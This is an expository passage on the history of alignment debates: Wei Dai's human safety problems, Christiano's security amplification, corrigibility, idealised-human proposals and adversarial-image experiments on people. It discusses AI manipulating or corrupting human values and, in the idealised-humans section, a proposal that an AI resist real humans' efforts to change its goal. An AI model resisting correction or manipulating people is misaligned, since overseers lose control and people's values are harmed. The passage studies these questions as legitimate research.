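By 2016 researchers were also working on **inverse reinforcement learning**, in which an AI system observes what a person does and infers which goals would explain it. In a cooperative version called CIRL, the person and the machine pursue the person's goal together, but only the person knows what it is.

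In a discussion under a post by Armstrong about these methods, Dai said that some form of CIRL might be enough if people had well-defined values and were irrational in predictable ways, provided that researchers also solved other technical problems such as corrigibility. For example, an AI that knew someone often forgot appointments would not conclude that he liked missing them. Dai worried that some researchers believed people really were like this, or gave policymakers that impression by leaving out the harder problems.

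The harder problem was that most people do not know what their values are or how to find out. Some think they know and are wrong, and Dai suspected that this might apply to the great majority of people. Designers would then have to build a competitive, aligned system around "a core who doesn't know what their values are". Observing people cannot solve this by itself, because a person with no settled goal has none for their behaviour to reveal.

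Dai also expected AI to make the gap larger. Computers have helped earliest and most with activities that people understand in mathematical terms, such as scientific calculation, chess and the search for proofs. People can't say exactly what they are doing when they work out their values, or how they would recognise a correct answer, so he expected moral philosophy to be among the last activities to benefit much from AI. People might gain the power to remake the world long before they got any better at deciding what to do with it. AI systems now produce large numbers of new mathematical results, which fits the first half of this prediction but doesn't show how much AI can help with moral philosophy.

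One researcher in the discussion agreed that AI might speed up technology more than philosophy, but thought Dai was overestimating the difference. He tentatively expected philosophical mistakes to do only modest harm over the next "subjective century", meaning a century's worth of thinking, however fast it happens. He was more confident that metaphilosophy and AI control were separate problems, and that worries about the first should not discourage work on the second. Another participant thought simulated people could do the philosophy after the AI was running, much as Christiano had proposed in 2012.

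Dai said he did not want to discourage researchers who knew about the philosophical problems and had a plan that might work despite them. He knew of no other approach that would be a more productive use of his opponent's time. He was objecting to the assumption that the person the AI learns from already has the answer.

### Security amplification

Christiano's later designs used real people during training, and he recognised that someone could trick, threaten or confuse them. Searching for whatever earns a person's approval increases this risk, for the reason Armstrong had given. One participant in a discussion of such designs thought the result might be "some kind of a hyper-efficient memetic virus", an idea that spreads because it is so persuasive.

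In *Security amplification* (2016), Christiano proposed a way to make the human part of an AI harder to fool. He assumed that any person has some bad inputs, meaning messages that lead them to do something far from what anyone wanted. The cause might be a clever lie, a threat or a fault in the screen they read the message on. An AI that learns to imitate this person well will have the same weaknesses.

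Christiano measured security by how hard it is to find a bad input. The share of inputs that are bad is a less useful measure because, as with adversarial examples, very rare bad inputs can still be easy to find.

The method alternates between two steps. In the first, many copies of the current system answer a question together, but no copy reads the whole question. One copy receives a short description and asks smaller questions about it. Other copies answer those or divide them again, and each answer goes back to the copy that asked. In the second step, as in iterated amplification, a new model learns to imitate the whole group, and copies of that model form the next group.

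The woman with the will, for example, did not notice that "owe" changed its meaning halfway through an argument. In a group like this, one copy might list every sentence that contains the word. Others would each read one sentence and state what "owe" means in it, and another would compare their answers. None of them would have been swayed by the argument as a whole. To fool the group, an attacker would need wording that misled several copies about their own sentences, or that corrupted the copy that combined the answers. Such messages should be rarer and harder to find.

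Repeating the steps is worthwhile if each round multiplies the difficulty of an attack. Suppose an attacker needs a thousand attempts to find a message that fools the first person. If each round doubles this number, ten rounds raise it to about a million. If each round only adds another thousand, ten rounds raise it to 11,000, which a computer might get through in seconds.

Christiano noted that the starting person has to be fairly secure already. He thought people were, since other people cannot reliably exploit them. He also noted that the method would remove only weaknesses that came from the human, not any that the learning process introduced. He later added that this way of splitting up questions could not work by itself.

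Moral judgement may also fail when it is split into small tasks. Checking a word for consistency divides easily, but deciding whether a dependent brother has a claim on someone's estate may require one person to consider the whole situation. A group of copies who each see one sentence could be very hard to trick and still be unable to judge the claim wisely. Security amplification therefore works better against a wrong argument that everyone finds convincing than in a situation that nobody is prepared to judge.

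### Exact imitations and a well-meaning messiah

In spring 2018 Yudkowsky criticised Christiano's plans for amplification. He granted for the sake of argument that someone could build an exact imitation of a human, and said it would have "exactly the same alignment properties as the human". This would not be true of an AI that learned to maximise a person's approval, because it might win approval in ways the person would never have chosen. Yudkowsky considered some people safe enough to imitate, and named Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman. He said he would more or less accept someone giving them the keys to the universe if he expected them to hand the keys back.

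Yudkowsky offered the remark as a point in favour of exact imitation. In *Security amplification*, Christiano had described the same inheritance as a weakness, since an exact copy of a person fails wherever the person fails. The two views are compatible if the person only has to get through a short, fairly normal period before giving up control, but they conflict if the copy has to judge things that no human has ever judged.

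A commenter later used Yudkowsky's remark to argue that moral reasoning at Christiano's level might be enough for an acceptable future. The reply was that morality was not the hard part, and that someone must also be able to tell whether people in a proposed world really understand and control their situation. On this view, a powerful search for outcomes that look good to someone of Christiano's ability would be unwise whatever one thought about ethics, though his reasoning would be adequate if nobody else were building AI that reasoned better.

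Alex Zhu discussed more directly whether the human could be trusted in two posts that spring. One was about a superintelligent messiah who sincerely tries to help his followers, and they all know he is sincere. Zhu thought such a messiah could be corrigible in Christiano's sense and still lead his followers to a terrible outcome. They might, for example, choose a life of bliss before they had thought about whether animals suffer. One objection is that they would obviously have cared about animals if they had reflected on it. Zhu answered that "they never got around to that before blissing themselves out".

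One critic, using Yudkowsky's idea of corrigibility, thought Zhu had underrated it. Zhu had left out the word "help" when quoting Christiano's list of what a corrigible AI should do, which made the AI seem to make decisions itself rather than help people make them. The critic also argued that a corrigible messiah who poisoned a few followers would stop when the others told him to. The messiah could in theory poison everyone at once, but if he believed he was doing good, he would have no reason to hide his plans. Zhu corrected the quotation and agreed that corrigibility would probably prevent extinction, but he still expected an enormous loss of moral value, which he considered about as bad.

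The critic accepted much of Zhu's conclusion. He agreed that the outcome with an AI that defers to people depends mostly on whether those people are good at philosophy, and that they have to cope with a sudden increase in their own power. He wanted them to use the AI first to make the world stable, and to postpone the large questions until they had thought for longer. He also suggested restricting the AI to a narrow field or having it quantilize, which means choosing at random from the better options instead of always taking the best. Quantilizing resembles Armstrong's advice to search less, and it has the same weakness if the better-looking options are worse in ways nobody can see.

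Zhu said this had changed his mind more than anything else in the reply, and he now thought limiting an AI's power could greatly reduce the risk of manipulation. But he found it hard to imagine an AI that understood people well enough to be corrigible and was superhuman at engineering or global strategy without also being superhuman at persuasion. He doubted that such an AI could avoid corrupting people even if it tried. The later contests between AI systems and champion debaters give his view some support, although the AI's lead came from the speed and length of its replies, which designers can restrict.

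Zhu put the thesis of the other post in its title, *Metaphilosophical competence can't be disentangled from alignment*. The critic agreed with what he took to be the main message of the revised messiah post, that people in charge of a very powerful tool "could drive themselves into a suboptimal fixed point due to insufficient philosophical sophistication". People at a fixed point don't want to change anything. The messiah's blissful followers, for example, would never ask him about the animals.

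## The 2018 posts that named the problem

In a November 2018 LessWrong comment thread, Dai and another alignment researcher debated when an AI should ask people for permission. The other researcher thought a well-meaning AI could get a human's approval before doing anything a human would find crazy. Employees already do something similar, since most can tell which decisions to make themselves and which to bring to a manager. The AI would need only a fair idea of what would alarm people, not an exact definition of an irreversible action.

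### A badly designed AI

Dai replied that the researcher should think of the human as "a really badly designed AI". Nobody understands its architecture, its code is tangled and full of security holes, and it doesn't know its final goals. People call it safe only because it has passed tests on a very narrow range of inputs. If a much more powerful AI asks it to approve arbitrary plans, some of those plans will fall well outside what the tests covered.

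Dai concluded that the powerful AI must find smaller questions that the human can safely handle, then infer from her answers what she would say about the whole plan if she could safely consider it.

Suppose an AI has designed an implant that removes grief. If it gives a woman a vivid demonstration and asks whether she wants the implant, the demonstration may change what she wants. It could ask instead whether she would choose to stop missing her dead father, and whether she would mind if her children never missed her. Her life has prepared her for these questions. But the AI still has to infer from her answers whether she would approve of the implant, and it can't check its conclusion by asking her about the implant. Dai pointed out two ways an AI that was bad at this could go wrong. Even if it had good intentions, it might ask her a question that corrupts her, or it might draw the wrong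 conclusion about what she would approve.

The researcher suggested giving AI systems new tasks gradually, so that people had time to work out what they wanted. People would answer the AI's questions very cautiously and deliberate for a long time before approving anything with large effects. The AI could also learn from the clear historical evidence that power corrupts people and that others dislike the result. Dai doubted that history would help much, because protecting people's values would require the AI to predict which new technologies would change them for the worse, and each new technology would be a distributional shift from those it had learned about. The researcher agreed that some future dangers might have no historical precedent and did not know what to do about them.

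### An opportunity and an obligation

Dai put the argument into two short posts the next month. The *Human-AI Safety* index on GreaterWrong, a LessWrong mirror, dates *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* to 13 December 2018 and *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* to 16 December. Dai had a health problem that made typing difficult, so he condensed three planned posts into the first one.

The post opens with the claim that many AI safety problems probably have counterparts in humans. Dai warned researchers against assuming that humans are safe and then trying to prove, step by step, that a team of humans stays safe as it adds increasingly powerful AI systems. Such a proof has the form of mathematical induction, so it fails if the original team is unsafe, even if every later step is sound.

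Dai also thought designers should compare their designs by how much each one worsens human safety problems. Shah, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley who wrote a weekly newsletter about alignment, posted a draft summary in the comments to check that he had understood. Dai replied that it left out designers' duty to keep even an aligned AI from making the future worse than it would be if people had simply become more intelligent. Shah added this to the summary.

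Dai saw an opportunity for AI to make up for human weaknesses. People could transfer power from "probably unsafe humans" to new AI systems designed from the start to be safe. AI could also support people's existing safety mechanisms, such as moral and philosophical reflection.

A commenter called cousin_it argued the opposite, that reflection is dangerous and instinct guards against it. Someone might conclude from a grand theory of society that he should kill a whole class of people, but he would feel instinctively that killing so many is wrong.

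Dai answered with a situation in which no one's instincts have been tested. You are playing a game on a very powerful computer and discover that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. May you shut the game down? Does it matter whether you save it first, or whether you ever intend to resume it? What if you can't save it but could recreate the same creatures from a number that seeds the program? What if other copies of the game, with identical creatures, will keep running elsewhere in the galaxy forever? Refusing to shut the game down is also risky, because if shutting it down is permissible, leaving it running may use up resources that could have created more value.

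Another commenter tried to answer using a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who objects to any irreversible destruction of unique knowledge and perspectives. On this view, you may shut down a saved game if it might run again, and identical copies are expendable. Dai objected by imagining a universe of two isolated computers with one creature in each, where one creature can blow up the other's computer for a small reward. The attacker never had access to the victim's knowledge and so loses nothing when it is destroyed, which means the principle seems to permit the attack. The commenter replied that he had only meant the principle to fit a range of realistic cases.

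The exchange suggests that neither intuition nor explicit reasoning is enough here. People have no relevant experience to base their intuitions on, and a principle that sounds reasonable in familiar cases can give a terrible answer in a strange one. Dai later wrote that intuition and explicit reasoning are best seen as safety checks on each other.

### Faster weapons, slower philosophy

In the last of the three ideas, Dai returned to his worry that AI will speed up technology more than philosophy, this time using an analogy to the polynomial hierarchy, which computer scientists use to sort problems by difficulty. Problems near the bottom, such as sudoku puzzles, have solutions that a computer can check quickly. The next level up includes questions like whether there is a plan that works against every possible reply, where checking even one plan may mean going through an enormous number of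 replies. Each further level adds another "there is" or "for every" to the question.

Dai expected several approaches to alignment to speed up mainly the intellectual work that resembles the low levels of the hierarchy. Philosophy might be higher up or outside it, or people might not know how to express philosophy as a problem that is easy to check.

When a reader had trouble with the idea, Dai gave an example. In it, nobody has yet invented nuclear weapons when someone builds an aligned AI that is extremely good at developing them but only slightly better than people at everything else. Everyone would prefer a world in which nobody has such weapons. But if several nations have the AI and it serves whoever uses it, it speeds up the development of nuclear weapons relative to every other kind of progress and makes the future worse in expectation. The AI obeys its users, and the harm comes from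 its uneven abilities and the rivalry between the people it serves.

This comparison is with a world that has no AI. Dai accepted that the same aligned AI might still be better than a world with only unaligned ones. The reader then asked whether any corrigible AI, however it was aligned, would soon acquire the missing abilities so that it could serve its user better. If so, choosing an alignment method because it favoured philosophy might affect the direction of progress only for a while. Dai agreed that this seemed to be an issue.

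### Corruption by AI that means well

Dai's first question in *Two Neglected Problems* was how to stop aligned AI systems from accidentally corrupting human values. He described four ways this might happen.

AI might give people so much power, or put them in such unfamiliar situations, that their moral development cannot keep up. Their values would then no longer apply or would give "essentially random answers", as they might for the player with the evolved creatures.

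AI might also create options that part of a person's motivation can't resist, such as stronger versions of addictive video games and social media. Shah's summary gives the example of a paradise where everyone constantly takes recreational drugs with no side effects. He doubted that anyone there would check whether this was what they had wanted. A commenter thought one of the easier existential risks to imagine was a future where nearly everyone spends their life in addictive virtual reality, and wondered whether the problem was really neglected.

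A third route is the search for what people like best. Suppose an AI shows someone a design for a city, changes a detail, keeps the change if she rates the new version higher, and repeats this a million times. Attackers use the same procedure to fool image classifiers. Even though the AI's only goal is to please her, it may end up with a design that exploits some quirk in her judgement.

The AI might also produce moral or philosophical arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, either because someone asked for them or because it was trying to help. An argument of this kind harmed the woman rewriting her will.

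Dai acknowledged that people would invent new addictions and disruptive technologies without AI, but he expected AI to make matters much worse by default.

One reader asked why a superintelligent AI that shared Dai's values would not also dislike corrupting people. The reader reasoned that the AI would think of the problem, since Dai had, and would try hard to avoid it. Dai replied that many people do not worry about value corruption, and that under some alignment schemes their AI systems would not worry much either.

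He was not sure that even his own AI could protect him. It would face many choices it could not settle alone, and it might not know how to ask for his help without the risk of corrupting him. A very cautious AI might be paralysed or forced to make many poor but safe-looking decisions, and a less cautious one might corrupt him while trying hard not to. The same difficulty of finding safe questions came up in the November thread. It is also the best reply to the reader, because it applies even if the AI understands the danger and cares about it. How often it would arise depends on how many important choices an AI could not make from what it already knew about its user.

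### Manipulation on purpose

Dai's other neglected problem was the deliberate corruption of human values. He expected a world with many AI systems, some unaligned and others aligned with different owners. As he had said in November, if Alice stands to gain by manipulating Bob, she can still use an AI aligned with her to do it.

The incentive to manipulate exists even when the victim loses more than the manipulator gains. Suppose each of two people can gain one unit by manipulating the other, who then loses three. Each is one unit better off manipulating, whatever the other does. But if both do it, each ends up two units worse off than if neither had.

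Dai thought attackers would have an advantage because their goal is easy to measure. An AI can check whether the target now professes the right values, or behaves in ways that benefit its owner, and learn from the result. The persuasion researchers who trained a model on thousands of political conversations used a measure of this kind, the change in each person's stated opinion. A defending AI has to separate manipulation from useful information and honest discussion, and nobody knows how to define the difference well enough to train a machine on it. Cutting off all outside contact would work, but that would have to include other people, who might be repeating what someone else's AI had told them. Anyone who did this would also lose much of what helps people develop morally.

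Some defences do not require anyone to decide which messages are manipulative. For example, limiting the length and speed of an AI's messages, as in the test where such a limit erased its lead over the debaters, would weaken attacks.

The other asymmetry is between simple and complicated values. Someone who is certain that they want only the glory of their god, for example, can tell their AI to block every message that might change their mind. Dai could not give that order, because he was uncertain about morality and expected to learn from other people. He admitted that he might be willing to manipulate people whose values were very likely to be wrong, especially if they were trying to manipulate him, but he complained that they could defend themselves much more easily than he could.

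Shah did not see why value corruption deserved special attention. He saw it as one example of the harm that competing superintelligent systems could do even if they were all aligned, much as nations today risk nuclear war, and he would have preferred to avoid such a competition altogether. Dai answered that AI systems might solve the general problem by becoming very good at cooperation, perhaps by merging into one system in a way each side could verify. But the terms of a merger would probably reflect how much power each side had beforehand. If people with simple values win the contest over values, they will have more power when the bargaining starts. Shah had not got to this reply when he sent out his newsletter, but he returned to the question a week later in *Alignment Newsletter 38*.

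### Idealised humans as the final authority

Dai said these two problems had helped motivate the hybrid approach he had proposed three days earlier. It relies on an **idealised human**, a modelled person who reflects in safe conditions and whose conclusions guide an AI in place of a real person's. Dai's example is a whole brain emulation in a familiar, supportive virtual environment with other emulated people. The emulated person doesn't have to face bewildering new situations, and powerful agents outside the environment can't manipulate them.

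The proposal has four steps.

1. The designers give the AI a final goal that refers to the idealised humans, such as acting on their reflective equilibrium. This is the state people reach when they have adjusted their principles and their particular judgements until the two fit together.
2. The AI can't run the emulations, because they would take far too much computing power.
3. The designers therefore give it a hint, which is that it can serve the final goal by learning from real people. It might imitate them or infer their values from their behaviour.
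4. If the real people become corrupt, the AI may by then be powerful enough to stop relying on them and work out from its final goal what to do.

Suppose an AI has been learning from people for ten years. A new entertainment then makes most of them lose interest in everything else, and they order the AI to produce more of it. If its final goal were to satisfy these people, it would obey. The AI in Dai's scheme instead treats their orders as evidence about what the idealised humans would want, and it can decide that this evidence has become unreliable.

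Shah's draft had the AI turn to the idealised humans only once the real ones began to contradict one another. Dai thought this was too late, because everyone might become corrupted in the same way. He thought the AI should start estimating the idealised humans' conclusions as soon as it could. Even before that, he thought, it should protect itself from the real humans and resist their attempts to change its final goal.

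A serious drawback of that last requirement is that the AI would also resist the designers' efforts to correct a bad description of the idealised humans. One participant in the discussion saw no general conflict with corrigibility, arguing that an AI can be corrigible to an idealised human instead of to real people. Dai asked whether iterated amplification could produce such an AI, and the answer was "Yes." He still saw some tension, partly because even idealised humans might not be perfectly safe.

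The early period is also dangerous, because until the AI can model the idealised humans well, its best information comes from the real ones. If the real humans become corrupt during this period, the AI may learn their corruption. Dai claimed only that the AI would have a chance of getting past this stage.

#### Hitchens and the waterboard

Shah's main objection was that he would often trust people in a situation over idealised people reasoning about it from afar. He gave the example of the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who thought waterboarding was acceptable for interrogating prisoners. Some people offered to waterboard him to see whether he would change his mind, and he quickly changed it after undergoing the procedure. Hitchens must already have known that waterboarding was very unpleasant, but he seems to have learned something from the experience that no description had taught him.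 Shah added that an idealised human who had lived only in safe surroundings would face a distributional shift when judging the real world.

Christiano and Dai gave similar replies. Christiano said that if an experience would improve someone's views, the idealised version of that person can choose to have it. Dai said that idealised humans could familiarise themselves with more situations once they had found a safe way to do so. Real people, however, have to deal with unfamiliar situations whether or not they are ready.

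Shah had assumed that idealisation was meant to keep people away from experiences that might corrupt them. Once he understood that it let them wait until they were ready for those experiences, he withdrew his claim about trusting real humans more. The claim still appears, without the retraction, in *Alignment Newsletter #37*, which GreaterWrong (2018) dates to 17 December.

The reply works if idealised people can tell which experiences they need. Hitchens apparently did not know he needed to experience waterboarding until somebody offered it. Shah also noted that an idealised human might decline to be waterboarded even if the experience mattered for decisions about real people. Christiano granted that idealisation could distort a person in other ways, and mentioned the selfishness that had worried a reader of his 2012 design.

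Another commenter thought the word "idealised" was misleading, because the models might predict real people inaccurately or stay sane for only an hour at a time. They would often be worse judges than real people, and just as easy to fool outside their protected surroundings. The commenter thought they were useful because an AI can consult them where it can't consult real people, and they might design better models and environments to replace the first ones.

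Another comment sketched two ways to build the hybrid. The first uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims, such as the result of a long computation, before anyone has proved them. The simulation of idealised humans runs slowly in the background, and the method receives their statements along with those of real people. It learns how the two are related and predicts what the idealised humans will eventually conclude. The second gives the task of prediction to a group of human-like reasoners, as in iterated amplification. They would ask how a real person's circumstances differ from the idealised ones, and whether anything has compromised the information that person provides.

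#### Training the supervisors instead

Shah hoped for a simpler solution, training the people who supervise AI systems not to have human safety problems. Each AI would pick up the habits of thought of its own highly trained supervisors, so it would consider whether people were ready for a technology before handing it over. Dai observed that these supervisors would also have to stop people without the same training from running an AI. This would give a small group great power, and it might be hard to find training that reliably kept them from becoming corrupt. Shah agreed that this could be a problem but was not sure it ruled the idea out.

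Christiano pointed out that iterated amplification uses people in two roles. Some help train the AI, and training them better could make the AI more reliable. Others use the finished AI, and trained supervisors can't stand in for them because the AI is supposed to find out what the users themselves want. He compared the two groups to Google's engineers and visitors to its website. Shah said he had been talking only about the trainers. His proposal could therefore produce an AI that handled users more carefully, but the users would still have the same weaknesses.

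### Why had nobody said so?

Dai was puzzled that he seemed to be the first person to publicise such an obvious parallel. To him, the human brain looked like a machine intelligence that consisted partly of learning modules and that evolution had put together with little foresight, so he expected it to have similar safety problems. He had raised the point more quietly with people who worked on machine learning safety, but most had not responded. One of these attempts may be a comment, linked in Issawiki's notes on the term, under the announcement of a research agenda on scalable agent alignment.

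He suggested several explanations. Researchers might be absorbed in narrow technical problems, or worried about how it would look to call humans unsafe. They might be too optimistic to welcome evidence that their task was harder than they thought, or their institutions might discourage them from looking.

One commenter doubted that the subject was new, because people had already discussed whether the humans in Christiano's amplification scheme could play their part safely, and had raised similar questions in debates about CEV and unnaturally strong temptations. But they had not usually described these as machine learning problems in humans. The commenter thought this description was useful because researchers could check each known machine failure for a human version. Dai agreed with all of this but said it did not explain the silence.

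Shah offered more ordinary reasons. Dai had commented on a paper whose main author did not seem to use the forum, and researchers were too busy to read everything. Papers on the topic felt harder to publish. Some researchers expected to make AI safer little by little as it became more capable, so they could leave this problem for later. Shah also read silence as a weak sign of agreement, because people usually comment on a post only when they disagree with it. He guessed that most researchers would say in private that the problem was worth thinking about.

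Dai accepted some of this, but thought researchers who were leaving the problem for later should at least acknowledge it. He also noted that his comments might be the only substantial public ones on that paper, so there should have been time to reply to them all.

Shah and Christiano also had reasons for not stressing the parallel. Shah thought it was weaker than it looked, and Christiano thought the available solutions were quite different for people and machines. Shah had been applying distributional shift widely since about May 2018, and before Dai's posts he had talked, but not written, about applying it to human values. He had also discussed with colleagues whether humans have adversarial examples, but they usually meant examples that fool people's vision rather than their values.

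## Does the comparison with machine learning hold?

Dai compared people with machine learning systems in a few sentences and thought the similarity was obvious. Several readers did not find it obvious, and asked in the comments what exactly the two had in common and whether anyone could learn something new from the comparison. Later experiments are relevant to some of their objections, though none has directly tested Dai's claim about values.

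### Rare bugs or a small safe region

Christiano accepted that some inputs make people behave badly by standards they would endorse on reflection. He did not think many researchers disputed this, and asked Dai what else he meant by the analogy.

Dai replied that the comparison had changed his mind. He had thought human errors were like software bugs, which cause trouble in rare cases. He now thought that people probably behave sensibly only in "a small, hard to define region" of the situations they could face, and often behave badly outside it. He therefore trusted human judgement much less and expected the problem to be harder to solve.

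The two views call for different precautions. If human errors are like bugs, a designer can fix the known ones and let an AI ask for approval whenever it is unsure, because the approval will nearly always be sound. If people judge well only in a narrow range of conditions, any large change in how they live will probably take them outside that range, and their approval will then be unreliable however many known errors the designer has fixed.

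A toy calculation shows how human moral judgement could work in only a tiny share of possible situations without anyone noticing. Suppose 20 features of a situation matter to moral judgement, such as how long people live and whether anyone can copy a mind, and each is familiar in half of all possible situations, independently of the others. If judgement fails as soon as one feature is unfamiliar, it works in only one situation in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million, but everyday life could still lie entirely within that share. If people can cope with up to ten unfamiliar features, their judgement works in about 59 per cent of situations. The numbers are invented, but the share depends on how well people generalise, and the comparison with machines can't establish that by itself.

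Christiano then agreed that people might make critical errors in situations they cannot comprehend. He said this was a special case of the "corrupt states" he had already discussed. By then he and Dai disagreed more about how urgent the danger was than about whether it existed.

Another difficulty is that the analogy combines two kinds of failure. Shah described adversarial examples as failures of generalisation very close to the training data. In Dai's island metaphor, the bad behaviour lies outside the island, in situations far from ordinary life. If human values were as fragile as an image classifier, the island would also be full of holes, and a trivial change to an everyday moral question could produce an absurd answer. Dai's metaphor doesn't require such fragility and draws more on distributional shift, although a machine that searches for whatever someone likes best might find both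 kinds of failure.

### Reasoning in unfamiliar conditions

Shah had doubts about the analogy because people can reason explicitly and can often tell what they don't know, which should help them notice adversarial examples. He expected quick, intuitive value judgements to be "horribly wrong" anywhere outside current environments. He was not convinced that explicit reasoning would fail there too, since people have used it successfully in conditions very unlike those in which they evolved.

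Dai found it plausible that explicit reasoning would eventually reach correct judgements, given enough time and friendly people to talk to. But he thought it could be wrong very often in the short or even medium run, and that perhaps only a small fraction of people reason well enough to ever reach them. He also expected persuasive wrong arguments to mislead people who reason this way. Shah agreed on balance, but still thought the record of explicit reasoning made the case less obvious than Dai had suggested.

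That record is strongest where experience reveals mistakes. An engineer with a bad theory of loads finds cracks in the bridge, but someone with a bad theory of what makes life worth living may never recognise any evidence against it, particularly if the theory also changes what he looks for. Shah had spoken of the *probabilities* that explicit reasoning gives, and someone who estimates those well may still be bad at deciding what to want.

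Dai did think people had some protection, because intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other. When they disagree, a person feels confused and may stop. The check fails if both are wrong in the same direction, which happens often when people reason their way towards what they already want to believe. It also fails if one is strong enough to override the other. Even when the check works, it is unclear what a person confused about their own values can safely do next.

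He thought the mechanism might often stop people from exploiting one another, and that Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults might be examples of it failing. He doubted it would work against a more powerful search.

Dai then asked whether anyone had tried the same defence in machine learning, using different kinds of system to check one another. Shah knew of some related work. Combining several neural networks mostly didn't help, because an image that fools one tends to fool others, even those with a different design. Other researchers had trained separate systems to detect altered images. Methods similar to comparing a new image with the closest stored ones seemed harder to fool.

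A second opinion is useful only if it tends to be wrong in different cases from the first. Intuition and explicit reasoning work quite differently, which gives some support to Shah's optimism. But the same person's wishes and information shape both. A second person would be a better check, as long as the same AI had not been talking to them too.

### Instinct as the safeguard

Unlike Shah, Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, trusted instinct more than explicit reasoning. He gave the example of a man whose instincts stop him from acting on a murderous theory of society. Dai answered with the example of a computer game that evolves sentient creatures.

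Both examples seem right, and they don't really conflict. In Slepnev's example, a theory that may be new recommends mass killing, which people already have strong and well-tested feelings about. His safeguard works when a strange argument recommends a familiar wrong, which is also where Yudkowsky's ethical injunctions work best. Switching off a game is also a familiar act, but people's feelings about it come from games with nobody inside.

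Dai conceded that reflection goes wrong "pretty often". He saw no remedy except to learn to do it better, perhaps with help from AI. His own reflections on the game show the difficulty, since he said he was really unsure about all of them. He thought shutting the game down was probably acceptable only if the creatures could expect more bad experiences than good ones over the rest of their lives, unless their value to society changed the answer. On that view, saving the game and never resuming it might be wrong, because it would deprive happy creatures of the rest of their lives.

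He later suggested that intuition and reasoning should each act as a check on the other, so that neither can settle a disagreement alone. This is enough for the man with the murderous theory, because he can safely do nothing when the two disagree. The owner of the game has no safe default, because leaving it running also has downsides.

### How can values be mistaken?

One commenter had a more basic worry, that it was hard to see what a person's values could be wrong about. An image classifier that labels a dog as a cat is wrong because the animal is a dog, but the commenter thought a person's values are themselves the standard. Faced with two completely alien situations, the commenter expected to be indifferent between them, not to rank them at random.

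Dai had no formal answer, but he thought some values were clearly more arbitrary than others. Values that someone learned as a child about familiar situations, or that have a deep philosophical justification, seemed to him less arbitrary than a value caused by a cosmic ray hitting the person's brain. He thought a random verdict about an alien situation was closer to the cosmic-ray case, and he did not want an AI to maximise it. He also suggested that people value things in their mental model of the world, so an error in the model can misdirect a good value. Many ineffective charities, for instance, might be adversarial examples for whatever part of the brain estimates how much good a person is doing.

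Researchers who tried to make adversarial images for people faced a similar puzzle. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) pointed out that if an adversarial example is any image that a machine labels differently from a human, then by definition none can fool a human. They instead required that the image cause a mistake, and they treated the label people had given the picture before anyone altered it as the correct one.

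If value corruption is a change that someone would reject on good reflection, then the person's own calmer judgement can also supply the standard for values. People can be fooled at first and recognise the error later, which answers another commenter's argument that people either cannot recognise their errors about value, making the problem hopeless, or can recognise them and are therefore immune. This standard does not cover errors that survive any amount of reflection. Elsayed and colleagues noted that anyone hoping to fool people who have unlimited time would need a better source of truth than people's own labels.

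### Altered pictures

An attacker normally makes an adversarial image by using the network's internal workings to calculate which changes to the pixels will mislead it. Nobody can do this with a brain, so Elsayed and colleagues relied on the tendency Shah had mentioned, that an image that fools one system tends to fool others. They gave each of ten neural networks an extra layer that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does, then altered photographs to mislead all ten at once. The changes were visible, but people with time to look would normally still name the right object.

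Thirty-eight people then viewed four kinds of picture on a screen. Each picture appeared for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a flickering pattern that cut short further processing. Throughout a session, they chose between the same two answers: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage.

| Picture | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photograph | How well people do in so short a time | They made some mistakes |
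| Photograph altered to look, to the networks, like the other answer | Whether the alteration causes mistakes | 29 of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs did worse than on unaltered photographs |
| Photograph with the same alteration turned upside down | Whether any similar visual noise would do as much harm | 22 of those 35 did better on these than on the properly altered ones |
| Photograph of something else, such as an aeroplane, altered towards one of the two answers | Whether the alteration steers people's choice | People chose the targeted answer more than half the time for all three pairs |

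The result in the last row is the most informative, because poor picture quality alone would not push people towards one wrong answer over the other. The effect was clear when people answered quickly but was no longer statistically significant when they answered slowly. It was also much weaker than in machines. Two networks that were not used to make the altered pictures were fooled by them between 57 and 89 per cent of the time.

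With no time limit, the pictures generally did not fool people. This seems to support Shah's view that slower thought catches the error, and Elsayed and colleagues offered that explanation. But they also suggested that people with time to look might have weaknesses of their own that these pictures don't reach. The pictures were designed for networks that pass information in one direction only, while the brain also has many connections that run backwards. A search that used people's actual responses might find such weaknesses.

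In a larger study, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit. They showed people two versions of the same photograph. In one experiment, both pictures might show an omelette, one altered to make networks classify it as a cat and the other to make them classify it as a truck. Participants had to say which omelette looked more like a cat. In other rounds they had to say which looked more like a truck, so a general preference for one picture could not explain the answers.

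Each of the three main experiments of this kind had about 390 participants. In all three, people tended to choose the same picture as the networks, about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance when averaged over all sizes of alteration. In the omelette experiment, the smallest alteration changed each pixel by at most 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. People still chose the predicted picture 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. A neural network that the researchers had not used to make the pictures chose it 85.3 per cent of the time.

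The question about the omelettes is odd because people made few mistakes when Veerabadran and colleagues simply asked them what a single picture showed, even with the largest alterations in this group. The hidden signal affected people's choices only when the obvious content of the pictures didn't help them decide. People do share this sensitivity with machine learning models, but the effect on people is much weaker than one that makes a model mistake a school bus for an ostrich.

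Other researchers have disagreed about how similarly people and machines respond to adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) reports that people can reliably anticipate how a machine will label such images, including patterns that look like television static. However, people who can predict a machine's mistake do not necessarily make it themselves. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) reports that the agreement between human and machine labels was weak and varied widely between people and between images. Some of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, and it fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for details such as the answer options.

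These experiments tested perception, not values. The experimenters could count mistakes because what a photograph shows doesn't depend on what the viewer thinks. The results also don't justify a general assumption that people share the weaknesses found in machines. Veerabadran and colleagues got similar effects from two very different kinds of network, and concluded that people and networks probably respond to some of the same subtle patterns in natural images, whatever the network's internal design. This fits Dai's view of the brain as partly a collection of learning modules, but it gives no reason to expect the same overlap in moral judgement, where people and image classifiers have learned nothing in common.

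### Persuasive arguments

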